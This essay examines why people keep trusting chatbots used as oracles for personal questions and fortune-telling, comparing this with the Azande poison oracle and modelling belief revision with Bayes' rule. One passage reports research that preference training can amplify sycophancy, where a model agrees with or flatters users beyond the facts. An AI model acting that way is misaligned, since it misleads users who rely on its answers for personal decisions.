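# How oracle-style use of language models sustains belief despite wrong answers

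## What an oracle is, and how people use chatbots as one

Divination is a procedure for getting answers to questions that ordinary inquiry cannot settle. An oracle is the source people consult in divination, which can be a person, an object or the procedure itself. The priestess at Delphi was an oracle in ancient Greece, and a deck of cards can be one today. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have taken similar questions to chatbots, which use programs called large language models to generate text in reply to written requests. People ask whether to quit a job, whether a former partner will call, or what a spiritual experience meant. Some of the answers turn out to be wrong, but many of the people who received them keep asking. Anthropologists have studied the same persistence in older forms of divination for about a century.

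Scholars disagree about what counts as divination. *Divination* (Hong, 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense, communication with gods, spirits or ancestors, from a broad sense that includes any way of getting information that is implausible by the standards of present-day science. The narrow sense would leave out tarot and palm reading, which don't require any such being. In the broad sense, a method is divination if no credible mechanism links the sign to the outcome, however often the method is right. Hong's example is guessing the sex of an unborn child. A Chinese method that calculates it from the mother's age and the month of conception counts as divination, but judging by her food cravings doesn't, because a biological link is at least conceivable, even though cravings predict no better than chance.

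### Tarot and Bazi

Tarot began as a card game in Renaissance Italy and uses a deck of 78 cards. Prock, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe the usual reading in *Interpretive Cultures*. Someone brings a question, shuffles, and lays out cards in a pattern where each position has a meaning, such as past influence or future course. The reader then interprets each card by combining its traditional associations with its position and the person's circumstances. The Magician, for example, can stand for resourcefulness or creativity. Shuffling removes any causal link between the question and the card, so the card's relevance has to come from the interpretation.

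A Bazi ("eight characters") practitioner converts the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth into four pairs of Chinese calendar signs and reads character and fortune from the relations among them. People in China consult Bazi about the general course of a life and about particular decisions such as a wedding date, according to *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two people born in the same hour share the same eight signs, whereas a tarot draw is random. In both systems, somebody must still interpret the symbols as a statement about a job or a marriage, and people now give that task to chatbots.

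Chatbot fortune-telling has a large potential audience. Prock and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 30% of Americans reported using astrology, tarot or fortune tellers at least once a year. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (2026) reports that more than 2 million posts on the Chinese platform WeChat mentioned "DeepSeek Divination" in February 2025 alone, after the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular. Lin and colleagues read 1,045 posts about chatbot fortune-telling on two other Chinese platforms. Of these, 27% mentioned romance, 23% career, 16% general fortune, 11% academic study and 3.5% lost property. About a fifth mentioned Bazi. Many users typed in their birth details and told the chatbot to act as a professional fortune-teller.

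### What a language model can supply

A language model writes its reply one fragment of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference in wording can change the rest of the reply, so the same question can get different answers.

How much a chatbot's answers vary when a question is repeated depends on the question. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), five models each answered 270 computer-security questions ten times and gave consistent answers to 90% to 97% of them, depending on the model. Some of the inconsistent answers contradicted each other outright. When asked whether the web protocol HTTPS makes a site safe, one model answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees two things and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Moral judgments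 seem to vary more. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models rated healthcare dilemmas on a scale ten times each, and the typical model gave its own most common rating 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. The two studies measure consistency differently, so this comparison is only suggestive. Answers also vary between models. In *BaZi-Based Character Simulation Benchmark*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave one birth chart to three models. One model assigned it to a different traditional pattern from the other two, and so reached opposite conclusions about which elements were favourable and where the person's luck was heading. This is a single case, but a person who took one chart to three human masters might find similar disagreement.

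Training on human ratings also shapes the answers. Developers show people pairs of replies, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. If raters like replies that agree with them, this can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or give way to its user beyond what the facts support. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews research in which some forms of sycophancy grew stronger after such training, though the evidence is mostly observational. In the three collections of ratings used in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was the right response.

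A language model has no access to the future or to another person's mind. When someone asks whether a former partner will call, the model can draw on the user's own account, patterns in its training text, perhaps stored notes from earlier chats, and sometimes public facts from a web search. It can make a sensible guess from these, as an advice columnist could, but none of them records what the former partner is thinking. A chatbot is an unusual oracle because it has a sound mechanism for explaining a tax form but none for knowing who will call next Friday, and it answers both questions in the same confident prose.

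Skill in the rules of a divination system does not close that gap, and models' skill is uneven. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six models on four-option multiple-choice questions about Bazi, where guessing would score 25%. Five of the six scored about 84% to 86% on the theory of the system. When they had to interpret a given chart, the models averaged 43% on romance and 37% on career, the two topics that Lin and colleagues found people asked about most. A model wrote and checked the answer key, mostly from instructional texts, so the scores measure agreement with a version of the tradition, not whether the tradition predicts anything. Li and Huang do not treat Bazi as a validated forecasting method.

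### Asking for a verdict, or for help in reaching one

Oracle-style use, as defined here following *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), means asking a language model to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or wording on a subjective personal question. Most people who use a chatbot this way never mention tarot cards or birth charts. The paper sorts these requests into four tasks. Two concern what the user believes (understanding oneself or others, and judging what is right or likely), and two concern what the user does (choosing an action, and expressing oneself to someone). In each task, the model can act as an oracle or take a counterpart role in which the user keeps the final say.

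| Task | Oracle role and example | Non-oracle role and example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding self or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
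| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

The typology leaves out factual questions, fiction and impersonal business writing. It also leaves out messages that only describe feelings, because a reader cannot tell from "I am feeling sad" whether the writer wants a verdict.

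Cheng and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label tens of thousands of real messages from two public datasets. WildChat holds conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace is a smaller set from 2026 with 1,058 users. In both, more than 90% of the personal questions about beliefs were oracle-style. Questions about action split more evenly. In the two datasets, 44% and 45% of those about choosing what to do were oracle-style, as were 56% and 52% of those about expressing oneself.

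The 90% figure shows that people ask chatbots for answers in the ordinary way, but not that they accept the answers, because the study did not follow what users did next. Most people would ask a friend "Does this text mean that she is upset?", and few would think of asking for a list of possible readings. Cheng and colleagues devised the non-oracle roles as alternatives, knowing that they might be rare in practice. Gemini's labels are also imperfect. When two human annotators checked 30 messages that Gemini had marked "interpreter", one agreed on 9 and the other on 14. Many of the rest belonged under "evaluator", which is also an oracle role, or were not personal questions at all, so the error probably inflates the count of interpretive questions more than it inflates the 90%.

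The better evidence on change over time comes from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, which contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Within the same person, the odds that a personal question was oracle-style rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). At that rate, someone whose personal questions were 50% oracle-style would reach about 58% after a year. Oracle-style requests did not grow significantly as a share of all messages, however (odds ratio 1.09 a year, p = 0.24). The total number of messages was doubling each year, and requests for ghost-written text were falling. When writing and editing requests are excluded, the odds that a message was oracle-style rose by a factor of 1.30 a year.

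These donors were regular users who already took personal matters to a chatbot and had more than 50 conversations each, so their data is weak evidence about the general public. WildChat, which covers a different and earlier group of users, showed no significant change in the overall oracle-style share, although among personal questions the interpreter and evaluator roles became more common and the strategist role less common. The models also changed during these years, and neither dataset can separate changes in people from changes in the models.

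### Why a chatbot might invite such questions

Pascal Boyer's *Why divination?* (2020) argues that divination has an advantage over other sources of information because of "ostensive detachment": the verdict seems to come from the cards or the bones, which have no stake in it, whereas a neighbour's opinion might serve the neighbour. CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay by three researchers on an anthropology blog, extends the idea to algorithms, whose output also seems to have no author. The anthropologist Webb Keane, interviewed for the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?*, pointed to two features of chatbots' design: their workings are hidden from the user, and they give one answer with full assurance where a search engine returns a list of sources. Many chatbots now cite web pages, which weakens the second point for factual questions, but there is seldom a page to cite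 for personal questions such as whether a marriage will last.

A chatbot is less detached than it seems. Unlike a shuffled deck of cards, it can be influenced by what the person hopes to hear, because those hopes are part of the question. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of users who keep adding context and rewording until they get a reading they like.

In a preregistered experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that people sent more oracle-style messages when they believed they were talking to an AI. Each of the 520 American participants chose a real dilemma, such as whether to accept a job offer or write to a lost friend, and discussed it with a partner over six to eight turns. The partner was always one of three language models. Some participants knew it was an AI, while for others the model played a human and they believed it was another participant.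 Oracle-style messages made up 20.0% of what participants sent to a partner labelled AI and 11.1% of what they sent to one labelled human.

The models in the "human" condition were told to behave like a fellow participant, so they also wrote differently, and people may have been reacting to the style rather than the label. To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues compared only each participant's second message, sent after a single reply, and the gap remained (16.9% against 7.9%). It also remained after they excluded 68 people who had found the human partner hard to believe in. But even that single reply differed between the conditions, and isolating the label's effect would require identical text under both labels. Participants rated the two kinds of partner about equally trustworthy and changed their decisions by about the same amount. The experiment therefore supports only the claim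 that people ask for verdicts more readily in an exchange with an AI, and it doesn't establish how much of that the label causes.

### Which answers can prove wrong

The four oracle roles sort requests by what the user wants from the model, not by whether the answer can be shown to be wrong. The evaluator role, for example, covers both "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" and predictions about how a relationship will turn out. Studying what happens after a wrong answer requires sorting the questions again by what evidence could count against the reply.

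Some questions have an answer that the person asking will usually learn by a certain date, such as "Will I pass the exam in June?" or "Will the company hire me this month?" Others, such as "Is my ring in the car?", can be checked right away. A prediction with no date, such as "he will come back to you", can't be refuted in this way because it could always come true later, whereas "he will call by Friday" is wrong if he hasn't called by Saturday. Many fortune-telling questions are similarly open-ended. Lin and colleagues, for example, found people asking when they might become wealthy.

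Questions about values, such as whether to leave a partner or whether it was wrong to miss a funeral, are different because the answer depends on what the person cares about. Events still bear on the answer. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice and is miserable a year later has some evidence that the advice was bad, but can't be confident of it without knowing how that year would have gone in the old job.

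People also ask questions whose answers no event could prove right or wrong, such as whether a presence they felt in the room was their grandmother, or whether a dream carried a message. The answers can still comfort or disturb them, lose their interest over time, or conflict with their other beliefs.

Trust in an oracle is easy to explain when nothing can refute its answers. It is harder to explain when the questions will be settled by a known date, because people can then see the oracle fail. *When Rituals Fail* groups this problem with others, such as prayers for rain and charms against bullets, in which people keep using a method that does not affect the result they want. The CASTAC essay argues that divination is rarely concerned with truth, and that people value it for reassurance, consensus or permission to act. Hong replies that these benefits depend on belief. A card reading, for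 example, can settle a family quarrel only if the family thinks the cards might be right.

If Hong is right that people consult oracles largely to learn something true, it is puzzling that their trust survives wrong answers. Chatbots make this more puzzling because a wrong prediction stays in the chat history word for word, while a village diviner's client would have had only memory to go on. But the same chatbot may have been right that morning about a recipe and a train connection, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that expectations formed on factual questions carry over to personal ones, which would help explain the trust.

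## How the Azande explained the failures of their poison oracle

The Azande, a people of South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo, put their most serious questions to an oracle called *benge*. They gave poison to a young fowl and took its death or survival as the answer. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard did fieldwork among them between 1926 and 1930 and described the oracle in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). Azande could see that benge sometimes contradicted itself and sometimes got the future wrong, but they had explanations for both and kept using it.

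### The consultation

Custom required the Azande to consult benge before a marriage, a long journey or a big hunt, in serious illness, and in any accusation of adultery or witchcraft. Princes consulted it before choosing governors and to predict what the British district commissioner would do. The verdict of a prince's oracle was enough to decide a witchcraft case, without any other trial.

The Azande made the poison, a red powder, from a forest creeper. A chemist who examined a sample for Evans-Pritchard found that it resembled strychnine. Most fowls went into violent spasms after a dose, and about half of them died.

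The men met in the bush at about eight or nine in the morning, far enough from the houses to avoid witches and people who had broken a taboo. Whoever handled the poison had to abstain from sex for about five days beforehand, and from fish, elephant meat and two slimy vegetables for three or four. Owners of poison often gave the job to a boy in mourning, because mourning imposed the same rules and so nobody could doubt that he had kept them.

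This operator mixed the powder with water and squeezed the liquid through a leaf filter into the fowl's beak. A small fowl got two doses and a larger one three or four. Meanwhile a second man, the questioner, talked to the poison inside the fowl as if he were arguing a case in court. He set out the facts at length and repeatedly told the poison to kill the fowl if a given claim was true and to spare it if not.

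A full verdict took two fowls, and a death in the second test meant the opposite of a death in the first. Suppose the question was whether a man had committed adultery, and the first fowl's death meant he had. If the first fowl died, the questioner told the poison to spare the second fowl if that verdict was true. If the first fowl survived, he told it to kill the second fowl if the man was truly innocent. Azande accepted the result only when one fowl died and the other lived.

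| First fowl | Second fowl | Result | Probability if deaths are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Survives | Guilty | p(1 − p) |
| Survives | Dies | Innocent | (1 − p)p |
| Dies | Dies | Contradiction, no verdict | p² |
| Survives | Survives | Contradiction, no verdict | (1 − p)² |

### How often chance produces a contradiction

The last column assumes that the poison's effect is unrelated to the question and that each fowl dies independently with probability p. The two tests then give a valid verdict with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, which is close to what Evans-Pritchard saw, half the verdicts are valid. Valid verdicts are rarer at any other value, falling to 42% at p = 0.7 and 18% at p = 0.9. A random oracle therefore contradicts itself in at least half of all completed pairs of tests.

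The two tests would contradict each other even more often if both fowls received poison from the same batch. If half of all batches were strong and killed 80% of fowls, and the other half were weak and killed 20%, half of all fowls would still die, but only 32% of pairs would give a valid verdict. When both fowls died, the batch would be strong 94% of the time (0.64 out of 0.68). A man who blamed a double death on strong poison would therefore usually be right, even though the deaths were unrelated to whether anyone had committed adultery.

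The second test makes "guilty" and "innocent" equally likely when there is a verdict, whatever the strength of the poison, because each has probability p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the poison kills a fowl. The mathematician John von Neumann later recommended the same method for getting fair results from a biased coin, which is to toss it twice and discard pairs that match. The economist Peter Leeson has based a theory of the oracle's social usefulness on the oracle's randomness. But the verdicts are equally likely only if both fowls get the same treatment. The operator controlled the doses and might have biased the result, so princes insisted on scrupulously honest operators.

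In practice Azande ran into fewer contradictions than this arithmetic suggests, because they often stopped after one fowl, which left no second result to contradict the first. A man might begin paying for a marriage after a single test and leave the second for months later. A verdict from a cheaper oracle could also replace one of the tests.

### The explanations for a failed test

Evans-Pritchard called the reasons Azande gave for their poison oracle's failures "secondary elaborations". Such reasons explain why an oracle failed this time without casting doubt on its general reliability. *Revisiting the Azande* (Lombard, Braak and Hillary, 2024) gives a broken taboo as its example and adds that folk explanations of misfortune always come with a supply of such reasons.

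The 1937 edition of *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* lists eight explanations the Azande gave when the oracle failed: the collectors had gathered the wrong variety of creeper, someone had broken a taboo, a witch had interfered, the owners of the forest where the creeper grew were angry, the ghosts were angry, the poison was too old, a sorcerer had used bad magic against it, or people had used the same poison too many times.

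Several of these explanations were sensible ideas about a natural substance. Azande reused poison two or three times, added fresh powder when it weakened, and threw it out when it no longer worked. They also believed that sunlight made the poison stronger. In principle, someone could check whether a packet was old or had lain in the sun.

A broken taboo was harder to rule out because the rules covered private behaviour. A man who had recently had sex might get out of operating the oracle by saying "I have eaten *mboyo*", one of the forbidden vegetables, and everyone understood what he meant. But a man might also break the rule and keep quiet. Even the presence of an impure person nearby could spoil the poison, so after a failure people nearly always had somebody to suspect.

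Witchcraft was the most flexible explanation. Azande believed that a witch could harm people and corrupt poison without any visible act, and benge was the authoritative way to find out whether one had. If the oracle failed, a witch might have spoiled it, and people could settle the matter only by consulting the oracle again.

The Azande had some explanations ready before anything went wrong. Old men advised against using full-grown fowls because they died quickly, which the old men believed would not give the poison time to hear the whole case. They preferred younger birds, which took longer to die or recover and so, in their view, let the poison reach a considered judgment. A sceptic would explain the difference by dosage and body weight.

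### Testing the poison and doubting its owners

Azande did not trust every packet of poison. The 1937 edition describes how men tested poison that they suspected. They asked it an absurd question, such as whether the speaker would spear the moon that day, and told it to kill the fowl if he would. If the fowl died, they judged the poison bad.

This test is a real control because it asks a question whose answer everyone already knows, much as an engineer checks an instrument against a known weight. It has two weaknesses. First, if worthless poison kills half the fowls, half of all worthless batches will pass, and a weak batch will pass even more often. Second, a death counted only against the batch and a survival counted in its favour, so neither result could count against benge in general.

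The Azande also believed that some people's poison was better than others'. They would call one prince's oracle completely reliable and another's less so. Evans-Pritchard reports that they based these judgments partly on whether later events proved an oracle right, and partly on the verdicts of the king's oracle, which could declare a governor's oracle wrong. So they did compare predictions with outcomes, and they remembered some of the misses and used them to rank the oracles' owners.

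The king's oracle ranked highest. *Spiders In and Out of Court, or, 'The Long Legs of the Law'* points out, in a comparison with spider divination in Cameroon, that it used the same substance and technique as everyone else's. Its authority came from the king's position and the care his servants took over the taboos. Nobody ranked above him to catch its errors, and every error it exposed in lower-ranking oracles made it look more accurate.

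The Azande trusted human diviners less than benge, the poison oracle. They found diviners' statements useful for drawing up a list of suspects but unsafe to act on, and took anything important to benge for confirmation. They accepted that a diviner who failed might be a fraud, but didn't conclude that all diviners were. When they doubted a less trusted source, they turned to benge.

### Why the doubts did not spread

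Azande reasoned about failure all the time, so a lack of intelligence can't explain why they kept their faith in benge, the oracle's poison. Evans-Pritchard rejected that explanation. Horton (1967), in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, quotes him praising their ingenuity in explaining failures and their keenness in testing the poison, and concluding that "they reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs" but cannot reason outside it.

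Evans-Pritchard gives his more specific reasons in the 1937 edition, some in the chapters on the oracle and others in a long list about magic. One is that Azande mostly asked questions whose answers later experience could not easily check, such as which neighbour had caused an illness. If the oracle warned a man that he would fall sick at a new homestead, he built somewhere else and never learned whether he would have fallen sick there.

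Azande also kept trusting the oracle because their beliefs supported one another. They blamed every death on witches, so each death proved to them that witchcraft existed. Relatives then used magic to take revenge, and when somebody in the district died, they asked benge whether that person was the guilty witch. A yes confirmed their belief in witchcraft, magic and the oracle together. A Zande who doubted benge would have had to doubt the rest as well.

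Evans-Pritchard also thought that the Azande noticed particular failures without generalizing from them. Each household kept its consultations secret, so nobody pooled the results. A man who had seen ten contradictions knew only about those ten, and had a separate explanation for each. This may be the most useful reason on the list, because it requires no exotic beliefs and would apply to any group of people who consult an oracle in private and keep no common record.

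Evans-Pritchard's last reason is that the oracle was practical to live by. He kept poison for his own household, let neighbours use it, and found that following its verdicts was as satisfactory a way of running his home and affairs as any other he knew. Many everyday questions can be safely settled at random, such as which of two equally good days to choose for a journey. A wrong verdict on adultery or witchcraft could seriously harm an innocent person, but the accused usually had no independent way to prove the oracle wrong.

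### Was the oracle a failed science?

Robin Horton, an anthropologist who worked in Nigeria, gave the best-known general explanation. He called traditional cultures "closed" because people in them had no developed awareness of alternatives to their basic theories, and scientific cultures "open" because people in them do. Without an alternative, a challenge to one's beliefs threatens chaos. Horton describes a missionary telling an Ijo man to throw away his old gods. The man asked whether the missionary's God really wanted people to climb a tall palm tree, take their hands off and let themselves fall. On this account, people excuse each failure separately because they have no other theory to turn to.

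The Azande fit Horton's idea of a "closed" society less well than he suggests. They knew another way of judging adultery, because the British had imposed courts that ignored the poison oracle and relied on witnesses and circumstantial evidence. Evans-Pritchard reports that accusing husbands and accused men alike thought these courts inferior, since they refused the only conclusive proof. Horton could fairly reply that people can know about a rival method without being able to take it seriously. But that makes it difficult to identify a closed society without relying on the persistence of belief that being closed is supposed to explain. The reply also leaves open what happens when people who grew up with science consult horoscopes.

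Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, took the Azande as a model of belief in general. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he argued that a system of beliefs can be stable because it is circular. People answer an objection to one belief by appealing to another, then defend that one by appealing to the first. Since they meet objections one at a time, they never have to question the whole system. Polanyi thought scientists did this too, and gave the example of a theory from 1887 about how salts and acids split up in water. The theory failed for common salt from the start, but for about thirty years chemists measured the discrepancies, printed them in textbooks and kept the theory.

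French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, reaches a similar view from the philosophy of science. Scientists often work productively with theories that contain inconsistencies, and French argues that Zande witchcraft beliefs resemble such theories closely enough for one logical framework to describe both. If Polanyi and French are right, the Azande and chemists both excuse failures, and the difference between them may lie in what happens to the excuses afterwards. The chemists' tables of discrepancies stayed in print, where a younger colleague could look for a pattern in them, while the Azande's failed fowl tests left no such record.

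The philosopher Peter Winch objected to the comparison with science. In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), he argued that Azande did not treat the oracle's verdicts as hypotheses, so it was a mistake to criticize them as bad hypotheses. He drew on the Zande belief that men inherited witchcraft from their fathers and that an autopsy could reveal it. One proven witch would therefore seem to make every man in his male line a witch, but Azande did not draw this conclusion. Evans-Pritchard saw a contradiction that they had failed to pursue. Winch replied that they had no theory of witchcraft to keep consistent, and that an outsider who pressed the point had misunderstood the purpose of their statements.

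In a passage quoted in *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society (2006)*, Winch also compares Zande rites with Christian prayer. He suggests that both may "express an attitude to contingencies, rather than an attempt to control these". On this reading, a man who performs a rite for his crops is coming to terms with the fact that they may fail whatever he does. A failed harvest then doesn't refute the rite, just as an unanswered prayer needn't refute prayer.

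In *Understanding Alien Belief-Systems*, a criticism of the anthropologist John Beattie, the sociologist J. D. Y. Peel (1969) argues that people use magic because they think it works. To say that they are really expressing something is to overrule their own account just when an outsider finds it false. Peel adds that most people in a scientific society don't test their medicines either. They take them because others have told them that they work, and people's reasons for continuing to use a technique can be quite different from the conditions that led someone to invent it.

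On benge, Peel's argument is stronger than Winch's. Winch wrote about magical rites, and a rite performed over crops may well express hope or acceptance. But Azande asked the oracle questions of fact, demanded confirmation from a second fowl, discarded contradictory results and judged princes' poison by later events. Few households owned more than a dozen grown fowls, and they would not have used one for a second test unless they cared whether the first was right. Winch's point about the witches still holds in a narrower form, since Azande wanted correct answers to particular questions and had little interest in whether all the answers formed a consistent theory.

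Power is also part of the explanation, which arguments about logic tend to leave out. *witchcraft and selfcraft* reports anthropologist Michael Taussig's view that Evans-Pritchard overlooked the kind of power that knowledge creates when people put it into practice. Evans-Pritchard's own description supplies some of the evidence. Custom barred women from benge. Older married men owned most of the poison and could put a younger man's name before the oracle in an adultery case. A householder who skipped a required consultation risked his reputation and sometimes a legal penalty. Under those conditions, a person might use the oracle for years without much faith in it, and an observer couldn't easily tell.

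### What replaced the poison

The Azande of South Sudan no longer use benge. According to Lombard and colleagues, the practice ended around the 1990s, when war in Congo made it impossible to travel there for the poison. Markó found in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that people still speak of it with sorrow. They have adopted another oracle, *dabaya*, from their neighbours the Bongo. The operator cuts a chicken's throat, and the verdict depends on where the bird dies and how its body lies.

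Markó's *New oracles among the Azande* (2026) draws on two decades of intermittent fieldwork and criticizes Evans-Pritchard for presenting a static picture. Markó links the demand for oracles to war and upheaval, when accusations of witchcraft become public and people need a powerful oracle to judge them. In calmer times the accusations become private again. Chiefs now control dabaya through bureaucratic rules and use it to extend their authority as judges.

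The beliefs around the oracle have changed too. In *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)*, Braak (2024) reports that interviews from 2015 onwards never turned up an accusation of *mangu*, the inherited witchcraft at the centre of Evans-Pritchard's book. People now fear harmful medicines, which specialists sell. Braak describes a busy market in which clients must tell charlatans from real experts. Some specialists sell protection against bullets, and others a "vaccine" against COVID-19.

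This history counts against the idea that Azande beliefs all depended on one another. The Azande lost the poison and apparently the inherited witchcraft, borrowed an oracle from another people, and kept asking who had harmed them. Because a war ended the supply of benge, this history can't show whether they would have kept using it through any number of failures. But nothing in these accounts suggests that they gave it up because its answers were wrong.

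### Four predictions for other oracles

If the pattern depends on how people handle failure rather than on anything specific to the Azande, it should appear wherever people consult an oracle about uncertain matters. This leads to four testable predictions about people who consult chatbots.

1. People will charge failures to the procedure. After a wrong prediction a chatbot user should blame the wording of the question, a mistaken hour of birth or an outdated version of the model. The prediction fails if users typically conclude that a language model has no means of knowing the future.
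2. People will replace the instrument and keep the practice. A disappointed user should move to another chatbot, or to a human card reader, and ask the same sort of question there. Giving up such questions altogether would count against this.
3. Doubt about one practitioner will coexist with belief in the rest. Users should warn each other about a bad app or a careless prompt while recommending a good one, much as Azande ranked the poison of different princes.
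4. People will absorb contradictory answers. When a chatbot gives two incompatible readings of one birth chart, users should discard one, reconcile the two or ask again, and seldom treat the conflict as evidence that neither reading was informative.

The Azande were stricter with benge than chatbot users are in the fourth case. They fixed the meaning of each outcome before the fowl took the poison, and two matching results gave no verdict, even if the owner wanted one. A chatbot user has no such rule and can ask three times, then decide which answer counts after reading them all.

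Chatbot users also lack several of the pressures that kept the Azande relying on their oracle. No custom obliges them to consult a chatbot, no prince enforces its answers, and they can easily find sceptical opinions online. If they still trust chatbots despite wrong answers, then such trust does not require a closed society or powerful elders.

This pattern would not by itself prove that anyone was being unreasonable. A cook with a faulty thermometer also blames the battery, buys another brand and goes on measuring temperatures. The cook is right to do so, because he has good independent grounds for thinking that thermometers work. How far such grounds justify an excuse is a question about probability.

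## How much belief a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a chatbot reads a woman's birth chart and predicts that her former partner will call by Friday, and he doesn't. At least one thing she believed was wrong, but she can't tell which from the missed call alone. Chart readings may be worthless, or they may be sound in general and this one failed because she typed the wrong hour of birth or worded the question badly. The prediction follows only if certain background conditions hold, such as a correct birth hour. These are called auxiliary assumptions, and any of them could be the reason a prediction fails.

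The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics. A physicist always tests a whole group of hypotheses, he wrote, and when the result contradicts the prediction, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. The thesis seems to let people keep any belief, as long as they give up some other one. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) builds a psychological theory of stubborn beliefs on this problem.

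Astronomers have protected theories as Polanyi's chemists did, sometimes with excellent results. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers had found all the planets. A year later astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope. Le Verrier used the same reasoning on Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. The two excuses had the same form, but Neptune turned out to be the better one because observers could look for the planet and find it.

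Gershman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to divide the blame according to how firmly someone held each belief beforehand. Hong applies this to divination, and *When Rituals Fail* extends it to rituals in general. On this account, looking for an excuse after a failed prediction can be reasonable, but each failure should still lower belief in the method at least slightly.

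### One wrong answer

A numerical example shows the size of the loss. Suppose the woman asks only yes-or-no questions, so guessing would be right half the time. She is 95% sure that the oracle is reliable and 70% sure that she consulted it properly this time. The chance of a wrong answer is 5% if both beliefs are true and 50% if either is false, because the answer is then no better than a guess. Her two beliefs are independent at the start, so she can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each combination.

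| Oracle reliable? | Consulted properly? | Belief before | Chance of a wrong answer | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.665 | 0.05 | 0.03325 | 0.166 |
| Yes | No | 0.285 | 0.50 | 0.14250 | 0.710 |
| No | Yes | 0.035 | 0.50 | 0.01750 | 0.087 |
| No | No | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.00750 | 0.037 |

The four products add up to 0.20075, the probability of a wrong answer given her prior beliefs. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. In that column, the two rows with a reliable oracle add up to about 0.88, down from 0.95, and the two rows with a proper consultation add up to about 0.25, down from 0.70. One wrong answer has therefore lowered her confidence in the oracle by about 7 percentage points and her confidence in her own procedure by about 45.

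Her reasoning is valid. Given what she believed beforehand, by far the most likely explanation is that a good oracle received a bad question. But the result depends entirely on those initial beliefs. If she had been 70% sure of the oracle and 95% sure of her procedure, her resulting confidence in each would be exactly swapped, and her confidence in the oracle would fall to 25%. As Gershman points out, the mathematics is the same for central beliefs and auxiliary assumptions. Central beliefs usually survive because people hold them more firmly.

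Gershman also gives a formula, from the philosopher Michael Strevens, that shows why a failure lowers even the central belief. It covers the extreme case in which a failure is impossible if both beliefs are true and certain if either is false. If *h* is the belief in the oracle and *a* is the belief in the procedure, the belief in the oracle after a failure is *h* × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *ah*). The fraction is below 1 whenever *a* is above zero and *h* is below 1, so the belief falls. With *h* at 0.95 and *a* at 0.70, it falls to 0.85.

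Bayes' rule describes how the woman should change her mind after a miss, but she could follow it perfectly without having had any grounds for her initial 95% confidence. Astronomers in 1845 had good reason to trust Newton's theory, because it had correctly predicted the movements of many other bodies. Her 95% may instead have come from friends' stories, or from the chatbot's good record on recipes and train times.

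### Twenty answers

Odds are easier to work with for a series of answers. A belief of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1. Allowing for bad consultations, the woman expects a reliable oracle to be wrong 18.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50). She expects a worthless one to be wrong 50% of the time. A wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds that the oracle is reliable by 0.185/0.5, or 0.37, and a right answer multiplies them by 0.815/0.5, or 1.63. One of each multiplies the odds by about 0.60, so a right answer does not make up for a wrong one.

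Suppose the oracle is worthless and, over twenty questions, gives ten right answers and ten wrong ones. Each consultation has its own 70% chance of being proper. If the woman counts all twenty answers, her odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 0.12 to 1, and her belief falls from 0.95 to about 0.11. She ends up close to the truth even though she started with strong faith and had an excuse for every wrong answer.

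If she forgets five of the ten misses, the ten hits and five remaining misses multiply the odds by 0.92, which leaves her belief at about 0.95, where it began. Forgetting six would raise it to 0.98. She could follow Bayes' rule correctly all her life and still believe in a worthless oracle, because her list of outcomes is wrong.

Excuses work differently from forgetting. If *c* is her probability that a consultation was done properly, a hit multiplies the odds by 1 + 0.9*c* and a miss by 1 − 0.9*c*. The table shows what happens as the excuse "I must have consulted it badly" becomes more believable.

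| Belief in a proper consultation | Factor for a hit | Factor for a miss | Belief after one miss | Belief after 10 hits and 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no excuse available) | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | below 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
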